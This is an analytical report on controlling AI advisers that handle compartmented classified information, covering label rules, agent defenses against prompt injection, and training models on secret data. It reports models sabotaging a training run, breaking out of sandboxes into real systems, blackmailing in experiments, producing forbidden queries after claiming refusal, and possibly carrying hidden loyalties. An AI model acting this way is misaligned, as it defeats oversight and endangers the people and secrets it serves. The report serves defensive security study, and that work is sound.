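If an AI adviser's answer draws only on sources the analyst is allowed to read, it breaks no access rule while it stays on the analyst's screen. It may break one if it is passed to someone who is not allowed to read all of those sources. Deleting the session when it ends may not remove every copy, because chat histories, logs and backups can keep them, and an adviser with a memory keeps some by design.

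### Labels and the Bell–LaPadula rules

In a series of reports written between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation worked out how to decide where an answer may go when a computer holds several kinds of secrets. Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, traces the history of their model and argues that it is still the right foundation for modern networks.

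Every document and every user has a *label*, which consists of a classification level and a set of compartments. A report on an Iraqi port might have the label Secret {IRAQ}, and a report on fleet movements Top Secret {NAVY}. (Real compartments have code names.) A document that belongs to no compartment has the empty set, { }.

One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its set includes every compartment in the other set. In symbols, with L for the level and C for the compartments:

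(L₁, C₁) ≤ (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≤ L₂ and C₁ ⊆ C₂

Top Secret {IRAQ, NAVY} dominates Secret {IRAQ}. But neither Top Secret {IRAQ} nor Secret {NAVY} dominates the other, because each lacks a compartment the other has, and a higher level does not make up for a missing compartment.

Two rules follow:

- *No read up*: a user or program may read a document only if its own label dominates the document's label.
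- *No write down*: a user or program may write to a destination only if the destination's label dominates its own.

The ban on reading up is ordinary secrecy: no one may read material above their clearance. The ban on writing down, which stops information from moving into less protected files, is aimed at programs rather than people. A general with a Top Secret clearance may still write an unclassified letter. But a program that has read a secret might copy it into a less protected file, through a fault or by design, and the computer cannot reliably tell from the text whether it contains the secret. A language model is an extreme case because it can restate a secret in words that appear nowhere in the source.

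The computer therefore ignores the wording of a text and calculates a label from its sources. Anything made from two sources gets the higher of their levels and all of their compartments:

(L₁, C₁) combined with (L₂, C₂) = (the higher of L₁ and L₂, C₁ ∪ C₂)

If an analyst cleared for Top Secret {IRAQ, NAVY} asks the adviser to compare the port report with the fleet report, the adviser may read both on the analyst's behalf, because the analyst's label dominates both reports' labels. The context then takes the higher of the two reports' levels, Top Secret, and all of their compartments, {IRAQ, NAVY}. Anything the adviser writes from that context gets the same label.

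The analyst may read the answer but may not send it to a colleague with clearance for Top Secret {IRAQ}, because that clearance does not include NAVY. This holds even if the answer uses only the port report, which the colleague could have read directly. The system can track what went into the context but not which parts shaped the answer.

Costa and colleagues describe another way to do the same calculation, in which a label is the list of people who may read something. When the adviser combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. If 40 people may read the port report and 30 may read the fleet report, but only six may read both, then only those six may read the adviser's comparison.

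### How labels climb during a session

A combined label can only stay the same or become stricter, so the label gets stricter over a long session. The table shows the same analyst's work over a morning.

| The adviser reads | Label of the document | Label of the context afterwards | May the adviser write to the {IRAQ} colleague? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public shipping schedule | Unclassified { } | Unclassified { } | Yes |
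| The port report | Secret {IRAQ} | Secret {IRAQ} | Yes |
| The fleet report | Top Secret {NAVY} | Top Secret {IRAQ, NAVY} | No |
| A newspaper article | Unclassified { } | Top Secret {IRAQ, NAVY} | No |

By the last row, the adviser cannot even send the colleague a summary of a newspaper article. The session's label can't rise above the analyst's own, because the adviser may never read anything above that level. The problem is therefore worst for officials with the most access, since a session for someone with a dozen compartments can end with a label that hardly anyone else in the building is cleared for.

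The obvious solution is to start a new session, which empties the context and resets the label, but the analyst then has to repeat any background the adviser still needs. Costa and colleagues also cite a more permissive method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and rewrites it from those messages alone. In the example, a reply based only on the port report could go to the colleague as Secret {IRAQ}.

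Sometimes an agency wants information to move down, as when it publishes a total without the reports behind it. Bell and LaPadula allowed *trusted* programs and users to break the ban on writing down. In Logrippo's example, a company's trusted program turns detailed sales data into statistics, removes the names of the shops and passes the result to a department that may not see the original figures. Such a program does one narrow thing, and people can inspect it. A language model would be a poor choice for that job because nobody can inspect it well enough to know what it will leave in.

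Logrippo also objects to a later version of the theory, which assumes that any two labels can be properly combined. In some organizations, two bodies of information should never come together. The company in the example has two analysis centers that may not see each other's results, so no reader should have a label that covers both. Governments have similar cases, such as an investigation and the office under investigation. A system that only calculates combined labels will calculate one for these cases too. If someone has permission for both bodies of information, the adviser will read both unless the agency has a separate rule against it.

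### What a label leaves out

Labels describe compartments well, but need-to-know depends on the task, which labels don't record. An analyst with clearance for {IRAQ, NAVY} has the same label when writing about fuel shipments as when writing about a hostage. A compartment might contain 40,000 documents, and the Bell–LaPadula rules would let an AI adviser search them all for either paper.

People have always used compartments as a rough substitute for judging which documents a task needs. This worked tolerably because nobody can read 40,000 documents. An AI adviser with retrieval can search all of them in seconds, so it matters much more when a compartment allows access to documents the task doesn't need.

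Ji and colleagues show why software can't easily close this gap. They define overreach by an agent as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfill the user's request. This is a strict form of least privilege and would be a good rule to enforce, but they concede that the smallest set is often not known in advance.

Agencies can approximate need-to-know with cruder tools. They can build a separate library for each project, as in German's example, attach a case number to each request, or let permissions lapse when a deadline passes. Each method divides a compartment into smaller ones that somebody has to maintain. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." If the model gets too little information, it can't do its job.

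### Asking the model to enforce the rules

A simpler approach would be to tell the model who is asking and what the rules are, and let it decide. This might even match access to the needs of a task better than labels do. Klisura and colleagues tested how well the approach works on databases, where one can determine exactly which requests a rule permits.

Researchers took two large collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles. One role could read everything, and the others could read only some tables or columns. The model received a question, the user's role and the access policy. It had to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, if the role allowed access to the data, and refuse otherwise. For instance, if a clerk with no right to see salaries asked for the average salary, the model should refuse.

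The researchers compared three methods. In the simplest, one model received a prompt and made the whole decision. In the two-step check, one model wrote the query and another compared it with the policy. The last method was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, here of permitted and forbidden requests. These are the results on BIRD, the harder collection, in percent:

| Method | Forbidden requests allowed, short policy | Forbidden requests allowed, long policy | Correct queries when access was allowed |
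|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | 12.8 | 19.2 | 30.5 |
| Two-step check (GPT-4o-mini) | 5.5 | 33.0 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning (Mistral-7B) | 8.0 | 40.0 | 34.2 |

The two-step check was the safest with short policies. With long policies, averaging about 23,000 characters, it let through a third of forbidden requests, and the fine-tuned model did even worse. Real access rules in a large agency would be at least that long.

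The exact rates deserve some caution because the study also reports that the two-step check caught 97 percent of forbidden requests under long policies, which is hard to reconcile with a 33 percent failure rate. But the overall accuracy of refusals also fell for every method as policies grew longer, so the trend is probably real.

Safety and usefulness did not always conflict. On Spider, the easier collection, the two-step check raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct queries from 42 to 68 percent when the prompts contained no examples. Fine-tuning on Spider raised Mistral's share to 76 percent. But that training did not carry over well to BIRD, a collection Mistral had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and needless refusals, the fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.93 on Spider and 0.66 on BIRD.

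One kind of error would worry any security officer. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

These models were small, and current ones would surely do better. But the researchers produced their answer key with an ordinary program that compared each query with the permissions, so that program was correct by definition. An agency whose rules are explicit enough to test a model on can give them to such a program and leave the model out of the decision.

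A model deciding whether to disclose something relies on a conversation that the person seeking the information helps to write. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem, which better models would not remove. The paper examines an earlier defense that told a model to verify identity and obtain consent whenever someone requested private information. Under the attacks its designers anticipated, the defense leaked only 2 to 3 percent of private items. Leakage rose to between 44 and 76 percent when the researchers disguised their requests, for example as ordinary shared work, because the model did not recognize them as requests for information and never started the checks.

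### Enforcing labels outside the model

The check can instead go in software that the conversation cannot influence. To send an email or open a file, an AI agent produces a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can compare labels first and refuse the request.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for secrecy and one for trust. The secrecy label works like those in the Bell-LaPadula model. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written the text, and combining trusted with untrusted text gives untrusted text. Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES checks the labels against fixed rules. The agent may send an email only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, and it may not take an important action, such as a bank transfer, when its context is labeled untrusted.

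On its own, this would let one untrusted email raise the context's label and block the agent for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore hides some of what the tools return. If a document would raise the label of the context, the system stores it under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can still ask the system to send the named document to a particular person. In the earlier example, the adviser could forward the fleet report to a colleague with NAVY clearance while its own context stayed at Secret {IRAQ}.

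When a task depends on the content of a hidden document, FIDES can pass the document to a separate model that has no tools. That model can return a full answer, which also stays hidden from the main model, or an answer as short as yes or no, which the main model may see. A yes or no leaves little room for a hostile instruction, but it offers less protection for secrets because the answer itself can be secret, as with "Is there a carrier in the Gulf?"

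Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings, with 36 hostile tasks that an attacker tries to slip in through documents and messages. The agents ran on GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the label checks on, none did. This was true of the ordinary agent with checks as well as of FIDES, so the checks provided the security, and the hiding of documents mattered mainly for how much work the agent could still do. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

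| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (messaging) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of the loss. The exception was travel, where few tasks broke any rule and hiding documents only made them harder to complete. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks, up from 41, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to about 16 points.

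A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because some of them require actions the rules forbid. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and no rule can allow that and also block hostile instructions in files.

FIDES stops the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but someone who watches which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about what it has read. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because it would have blocked too much.

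*SPA*, published by Girrens and Wang in August 2026, closes more of this gap by making the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then goes through the plan step by step and works out the label of every result, including results that do not exist yet. If any step would send data somewhere it may not go, SPA rejects the whole plan. The checker also covers decisions. If the plan sends a message only when a secret figure passes some threshold, the message gets the secret's label, because its arrival would reveal something about the figure.

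SPA also keeps labels on anything it stores between requests. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker planted a false account number in the invoice, a system that did not record where the number came from would pay the attacker. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows the planning model only a description of it. When the agent retrieves the invoice on Tuesday, the label is still attached, so the checker can refuse the payment. In government use, a note saved from a Top Secret {NAVY} session would still be labeled Top Secret {NAVY} a month later.

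If a final answer includes something the user is not allowed to see, SPA replaces that item with a redaction mark and shows the rest.

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo and on a version of it in which each task runs over several requests. Both used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with label checks | Tasks completed, without and with label checks |
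|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.4 and 0.0 | 53.0 and 29.0 |
| Several requests | 0.3 and 0.2 | 62.5 and 35.3 |

The fixed plan provided nearly all the protection against attacks. In the single-request test, the label checks stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded against the plan, but they lowered task completion by 24 points. On this evidence alone, an agency might reasonably keep the plan and drop the labels.

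But the benchmark mostly tests hostile instructions and hardly covers the problem compartments exist to solve, which is a well-meaning agent sending a true answer to the wrong person. The FIDES experiment has the same weakness, since it hid documents only when they were untrusted, never because they were secret.

Most of the lost work also came from the trust labels. About half of SPA's runs stopped at the label check, typically because the plan fed text from an outside source into an action that required trusted input. Using secrecy labels alone may block much less work. FlowSeal, a system built by Shim and colleagues, controls only disclosure and leaves hostile instructions to other defenses. It marks protected records by their origin, and software outside the conversation examines everything the agent tries to write or share. FlowSeal held leakage to between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight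 kinds of attack and completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, against 75.9 percent for the best rival defense. It still uses a model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but that model has no access to the conversation.

The design of the rules matters too. Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database, and blocks only the paths between them that a written policy forbids. It stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The benchmarks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that outside enforcement need not cause the heavy losses seen under FIDES and SPA.

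For intelligence work, SPA's fixed plan may be a bigger obstacle than its labels. A plan can include a search for whatever ship a report names. But the model cannot change the plan when the report contains something unexpected, and unexpected findings are a large part of what analysts look for.

An agency could instead have a person approve each doubtful step. Anthropic tried this in Claude Code, its programming agent, and reported in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that users approved about 93 percent of the requests. People checked each request less closely as they saw more of them. Approval might work for a handful of serious decisions a day, such as releasing an answer to another compartment, but not for every file an agent opens.

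### Whether capable agents stay inside their limits

Most of this research assumes an honest agent and a hostile outsider. Ji and colleagues state explicitly that, in their model, agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. The Google DeepMind scenario in the previous section, in which Gemini sabotaged a training run on its own initiative, gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

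In November 2026 Anthropic published figures on how often its models go beyond their limits. It tested them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened so that a model could get around the restrictions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

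That is a twelvefold improvement on Mythos 5, and it shows that a very capable model need not be reckless. As with the blackmail experiment, a rate from staged scenarios does not predict the rate in a real office. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its conduct outside tests harder to predict. An agency that relied on the model's restraint in 2026 could have had either rate, depending on which version it installed.

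Real barriers have also failed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them internet access.

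There were only four cases, and Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. But the cases show that an outside limit can fail because a capable model finds a flaw in it or because a person sets it up badly. Permission lists and label checkers are software too, and could fail in either way.

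The damage a model could do is also growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and that such access was now routine. If a model breaks its limits a tenth as often but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is about the same.

The Pentagon's separate networks for Secret and Top Secret material rely much less on software permissions, but they do not keep an agent working on {IRAQ} out of {NAVY} files. An agency that expects to run very capable agents on JWICS, the Top Secret network, could keep its most sensitive compartments in separate libraries on separate machines and give each compartment its own adviser, with no connection to the others.

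## One model serving many compartments

Separate machines and libraries keep documents apart, but the advisers that read them may still be copies of one model. Compartments limit harm among human officials because each has a separate memory. Officials also differ in training and temperament, so a weakness in one rarely shows up in all the others.

Copies of a model are much less separate. They have the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. If an agency trains the model on secret documents, every copy learns from them. If an adviser keeps notes between sessions, the notes can carry information from one compartment to another. Even when no information passes between compartments, the copies have the same habits and flaws.

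### What the copies share

An adviser with persistent memory saves notes from one conversation, and software places them in its context in a later one. Suppose that on Monday an analyst asks about fleet movements, and the adviser notes that a carrier leaves the Gulf on the 14th. On Thursday the analyst drafts a paper on a port for readers who have access only to {IRAQ}, and the software places the note in the adviser's context, so the carrier's departure date could end up in the paper. Human analysts also carry information across compartments by mistake, but they have been briefed on what belongs to each one.

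The notes a model keeps between sessions are ordinary text, so software can label, search and delete them. An agency would do best to keep a separate memory for each label, because a single memory would soon carry the strictest label of anything stored in it. It could also do without memory, as many of the classified retrieval systems do by deleting each session.

But memory often comes with features that people like. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, offers files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that a user sets up for a repeated task). These hold only unclassified material, but officials who are used to them will probably want them on the Secret network too. The developer may also keep copies. German writes that documents given to a commercial model can end up in a temporary cache that the provider may be able to see.

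Weights are a harder problem because they carry no labels. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the model gets better at predicting the text it receives. A report from {NAVY} and a report from {IRAQ} change many of the same weights, and afterwards nobody can tell which changes came from which report.

A model trained on Secret {IRAQ} and Top Secret {NAVY} documents is a product of both, so the rule for combining labels makes the model and everything it writes Top Secret {IRAQ, NAVY}. A model trained on forty compartments could therefore serve only people with access to all forty, and an agency might have very few such people, or none.

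*Instances* (running copies) of one model can behave alike without sharing any secret information. In the Google DeepMind scenario, Gemini sabotaged the training run in nearly every trial, although each trial started afresh and the instances could not communicate. They acted alike because they were the same model in the same situation. A foreign intelligence service that wanted as many human saboteurs would have to recruit them one by one.

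Using one model in many compartments weakens any arrangement in which one instance checks another, because the instances may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of misleading report in 10 percent of cases. If a second reader has the same error rate but errs independently, both will miss the report in only 1 percent of cases. If the second reader is another instance of the same model, it may fail on the same cases, which would keep the combined rate close to 10 percent. An attacker who finds a text that fools one instance can also try it in every compartment where the model runs.

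### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents but not learn from them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, earlier training contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The new plan could put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into a language model's weights.

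Training data from the open internet doesn't include the reports that describe how a past crisis actually developed. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that a model trained on those reports could give more accurate and detailed answers about similar situations.

The defense official behind the report described several safeguards. A copy of the company's model would be trained in data centers accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would train models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and test how well they performed.

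These safeguards mostly protect the data from outsiders during training. They do much less to control who may question the model afterwards. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole department used one model, people without the right clearance could get secrets out of it. Mehta was not worried that the information would become public, since the models would be for military use only. The trial on unclassified images would not settle the risk of leaks within the department, because it measures how much training improves a model rather than how much information users can get out of it.

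It is unclear how far the plan has gone. In September, Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, but a company can tune a model in many ways without classified data. The startup Scale AI had done so by 2024 with Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model trained further on military doctrine, the laws of war and intelligence guides. Another kind of tuning changes which requests a model refuses. Contract documents that The Intercept (2026) obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", though the request does not show that OpenAI delivered one.

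The same lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four contain an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the military give each other data. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so the public can't tell whether any of that data was classified.

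### Getting a secret back out of the weights

An ordinary spill happens when someone sends a secret report to a system not cleared for it. The agency's security staff then find the copies, delete them and check the logs to see who opened the file. This routine works because the report is a distinct object in a known place.

Security staff cannot remove a secret from a model's weights by deleting a file. Every copy of the model contains whatever it learned, including backups and any later versions built from it. Staff also cannot tell who learned the secret from logs of who used the model, because an answer may have revealed it in different words or only in part. They would have to read the answers, and they would need access to the compartment to recognize the secret.

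A model remembers only some of what it has seen. According to research reviewed in *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), it is most likely to reproduce passages that appeared often in training or that contain unusual patterns. This can happen even when nobody is trying to extract the text, and Feldman cites a work by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) on how much training data models reproduce in that situation.

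Classified archives fit both conditions well. Most classified documents restate older ones, so the same sentence about the same source may appear in a cable, a daily summary and a dozen later assessments. Code names, coordinates and agents' names are also unusual strings that stand out from ordinary prose. An agency can remove exact duplicates before training, but it would have much more trouble finding every paraphrase.

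The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without that document, which researchers call *exact unlearning*. A 2025 review by Liu, Yao and colleagues, which Feldman quotes, notes that this method is often considered the gold standard and that pinpointing the influence of particular training data is infeasible. Retraining a large model after every spill would be extremely expensive.

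Methods that use less compute train the existing model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answer. Checking that they worked is harder than checking that a file was deleted, because staff can look for a file on the disk. If a tester asks a model a thousand questions and the secret never appears, the model may have lost it, or the tester may not have found the right question.

### Intelligence law assumes records

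Feldman argues that American intelligence law has the same difficulty with weights. Under the main authority, Executive Order 12333 of 1981, each agency has guidelines that the Attorney General approves. These rules are meant to protect Americans' information rather than to keep secrets, but like compartments, they assume that information comes in separate records that an agency can tag, search for, share and delete.

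In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on how the rules apply to AI models. If an agency buys a model and can't get at the training data in its original form, the purchase does not count as collecting that data. If the agency then trains the model further on information its guidelines cover, it must follow all the applicable rules on using, querying, retaining and sharing that information. Feldman works through what this would mean under the Defense Department's guidelines:

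- *Retention.* The department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If one training document reaches its deletion date, the agency may have to discard the whole model.
- *Dissemination.* Only people with a need for the information may receive it. Everyone who uses the model might therefore need permission to see its entire training set, which could be millions of documents, even if the model never repeated any of them.
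- *Querying.* Searches of such information must be narrow and have a written justification. The guidance suggests that a prompt to the model could count as a search of everything it was trained on.

Feldman concludes that these obligations do not make sense for a model, and that cautious agency lawyers will respond by forbidding in-house training. Agencies will then buy commercial models they can't inspect or adapt, and connect them to databases through retrieval. The guidance also covers retrieval, but in that case the documents stay in a database, where the old rules still work.

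The guidance can be read more loosely, because it requires compliance with particular rules "where applicable". An agency could decide that the rule on queries, for example, does not apply to prompts. Feldman considers this reading and doubts that a risk-averse general counsel would rely on it. The guidance was to be reviewed every six months, but no revision had been published when Feldman wrote.

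Feldman proposes to exempt models that have passed tests for memorization and that filter personal information out of their answers. In the longer term, the rules would apply to what a user sees rather than to what influenced the weights. This may be a good way to protect privacy, but it is much less convincing as a way to protect compartments, because the safeguards depend on recognizing the protected information.

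A filter can look for personal details such as names, phone numbers and addresses because they often have a recognizable form. Feldman cites a 2025 system, PrivacyScalpel, that reduced leaks of personal information to zero while keeping more than 99 percent of the model's usefulness. Secrets are harder to filter because they have no such form. "The harbor master is unhappy with the new minister" could be newspaper gossip or identify a source, and a filter can't distinguish the two without access to the secret itself.

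Another of the safeguards, *differential privacy*, adds random noise during training so that no single document has much effect. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set of possible results S,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S)

ε measures how much privacy is lost. With ε = 0.1, one document can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. But when k documents contain the same secret, the limit becomes e^(kε). For a secret in 50 reports, that is e⁵, or about 148 times, which is a very weak guarantee. An agency could add more noise, but then the model would learn less from the reports.

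The dissemination rule that Feldman finds absurd for privacy is therefore close to right for secrets. If nobody can show that a model won't reveal a document's contents, the cautious choice is to restrict the model to people allowed to read that document. That makes a single model serving every compartment impractical, so agencies have to look for a way to divide it.

### Ways to keep compartments apart

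The simplest way to serve many compartments with one model is to keep secrets out of the weights and supply them by retrieval. Everyone uses the same model, and an agency can remove a document by deleting it from the database. Feldman lists these drawbacks: retrieval adds delay, it needs a well-maintained database, and it may perform worse than a model trained for the job. An analyst who wants a particular report loses little. Retrieval is less useful for knowledge spread across thousands of reports, such as how a certain ministry words its threats, because no search will return all the relevant passages.

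An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment. Each model's weights would then have a clear label, and a spill would affect only one model. But someone with access to both {IRAQ} and {NAVY} would have two advisers, neither trained on the other's files. A model trained on both compartments would need its own label, and the number of possible combinations grows so quickly that ten compartments have 1,023 combinations of one or more.

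Computing power is also scarce. At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", as Harper reported. He wanted models of the right size for each job. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Forty of them would be cheap to store but expensive to run, because each has to be held in the fast memory of specialized chips while in use, and a small compartment might use its model for only a few minutes a day.

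Trained models also go out of date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the leading model changes "every month" and "maybe every week". Each time the agency moved to a better model, it would have to repeat the training for every compartment.

*Add-on weights* reduce these costs. The agency leaves the original model alone and trains a small set of extra numbers for each compartment. In the common *low-rank* method, a large table of weights W, with d rows and d columns, becomes

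W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, then W contains about 67 million numbers while A and B together contain about 262,000, or 1/256 as many.

All compartments can share one copy of W in the chips' memory, and the system loads the add-on for each session. Because the add-on is a file, the agency can label it and use ordinary software to block it from loading for anyone without access. If a document must be removed, the agency discards only the add-on trained on it and trains a new one. For work that needs two compartments, the system could load both add-ons, but they were trained separately and may interfere with each other. A combined add-on would avoid the interference but bring back the problem of the 1,023 combinations, though each one would cost far less than a full model.

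This method works only if nobody ever trains the shared weights on secret material. It also confines memorized material to its compartment but doesn't prevent memorization, so everyone admitted to {IRAQ} could still extract anything the {IRAQ} add-on had learned, even if their task didn't require it.

The last approach is to train a single model on everything and teach it to answer according to the user's permissions. That model could serve people with any mix of compartments. But all the secrets would be in the same weights, and only the model's behavior would keep them apart. Klisura and colleagues' database tests are discouraging, because fine-tuning did not make small models reliable at following long access rules.

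Even a low failure rate would be a worse problem with secrets in the model's weights than with retrieval. In retrieval, software can withhold a document from the model, but once a secret is in the weights, the only remaining check is on the model's answer. Most agencies should use retrieval by default. Add-on weights make sense for a large compartment whose members may all read nearly everything in it.

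### The developer behind every copy

None of these methods separates the compartments from the company that made the model. If forty advisers each have their own library and add-on but share the same original weights, the developer has influenced how all of them behave.

That influence can be open. A version of ChatGPT with minimal refusal rates would refuse less often in every compartment where the Pentagon installed it, because the change would be in the weights. Other changes could be secret, such as a *hidden loyalty*, which is a trained tendency to serve some person, company or government while appearing to serve the user. An executive might order one, an employee might add one secretly, or a foreign service might plant one by tampering with the training data.

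Compartments would not stop a hidden loyalty, because it would be in the model before the model was given any secrets. Suppose a developer trained a model to favor a certain shipping company. The instance in a procurement office might describe the company's late deliveries a little more favorably, while one in an intelligence agency might give less weight to a report that the company was breaking sanctions. Each could favor the company using only the files in its own compartment, without exchanging messages with the other.

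Compartments would also make the pattern harder to notice. A slightly generous summary in one office looks like an ordinary error. Someone would have to compare summaries from many offices to see that the errors all favored the same company, and compartments are designed to keep most people from doing that.

So far there is no publicly known case of a hidden loyalty in a government system, but agencies are not in a good position to find one. Feldman points out that they usually can't inspect a vendor's training data or audit the model's internal reasoning, and that a vendor's incentives may differ from the government's. In-house training, which Feldman prefers, would help only in part, because most such projects start from weights that a company has already trained, as Defense Llama did. Further training on military documents might leave a hidden loyalty in place.

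Emil Michael has argued that the government has power over the developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said in October, "You can't give models the control over humans". Export controls might well deter a company's leadership, but they would do little to stop an employee acting alone or a foreign intruder, and they can't change weights already running on a classified network.

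### What several suppliers separate

The Pentagon moved from one supplier to several for reasons that had little to do with hidden loyalties, though the move might seem to solve this problem. Michael told Vincent that relying solely on Anthropic's model had been a mistake regardless of the contract dispute, because any one model might fall behind its competitors. DefenseScoop reported that Michael had also told CNBC in May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

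The dispute showed the risk of such reliance. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled in August that this was "illegal and baseless", but a second case was still before an appeals court in September, and the migration continued. In October, Stan reported, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return. Because the Pentagon had other suppliers, it could drop one without losing its AI advisers, which limits any single company's leverage.

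Whether several suppliers also limit the reach of a hidden flaw depends on how the agency assigns them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each supplier's model has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw and that these chances are independent. An agency could use one supplier everywhere, divide its compartments among four, or make all four available in every compartment. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a flawed model is present:

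| Arrangement | In at least one compartment | In every compartment |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier everywhere | 5 | 5 |
| Four suppliers, each with its own compartments | 18.5 | 0.0006 |
| Four suppliers, all available everywhere | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Dividing the compartments among different models makes it more likely that at least one compartment has a flawed model, but far less likely that all of them do. Offering every model in every compartment gives up that advantage. A flawed model would then be available everywhere, although it would affect only the people who chose to use it.

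The Pentagon seems to be heading toward the last arrangement. Michael said that users of Maven, the targeting system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, so each suited different missions. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the department should let users "shop around". Kahn makes a good point that people who compare several models' answers learn that the models differ and may be less likely to overtrust any one of them.

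Comparing summaries from different suppliers' models is probably the best available check for slant. It requires at least two suppliers in the same compartment, but isolation means keeping most suppliers out. An agency could compromise by giving each sensitive compartment two suppliers and varying the pairs, so that no company's model is in all of them.

The figures in the table also assume that flaws are independent, and many are not. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the worst-performing models from five developers all blackmailed in most runs when they had both motives, so switching among those models would have helped very little. But when Lynch and colleagues used models as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never made the errors that Claude Mythos Preview usually made, so a second supplier would have caught most of them. Using several suppliers works best against flaws that come from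 one company's choices, as a hidden loyalty usually would. It helps much less against weaknesses that come from training methods or data that the whole industry uses.

Eight contracts may provide fewer than eight independent models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and they largely host models made by others. The new suppliers also include makers of open-source models, whose weights an agency can keep and study on its own machines. This makes the agency less dependent on the developer, though studying the weights can't reveal everything the model will do.

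Compartments can also share the software between the user and the model. Ask Sage, a platform through which officials question several companies' models, had 14,000 subscribed teams across 27 government agencies in April, according to German. Other contractors prepare files for retrieval or monitor answers. If an agency gave every compartment a different model but ran them all through one such platform, a single company would still handle every compartment's questions and answers.

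## How permitted pieces of information add up to secrets

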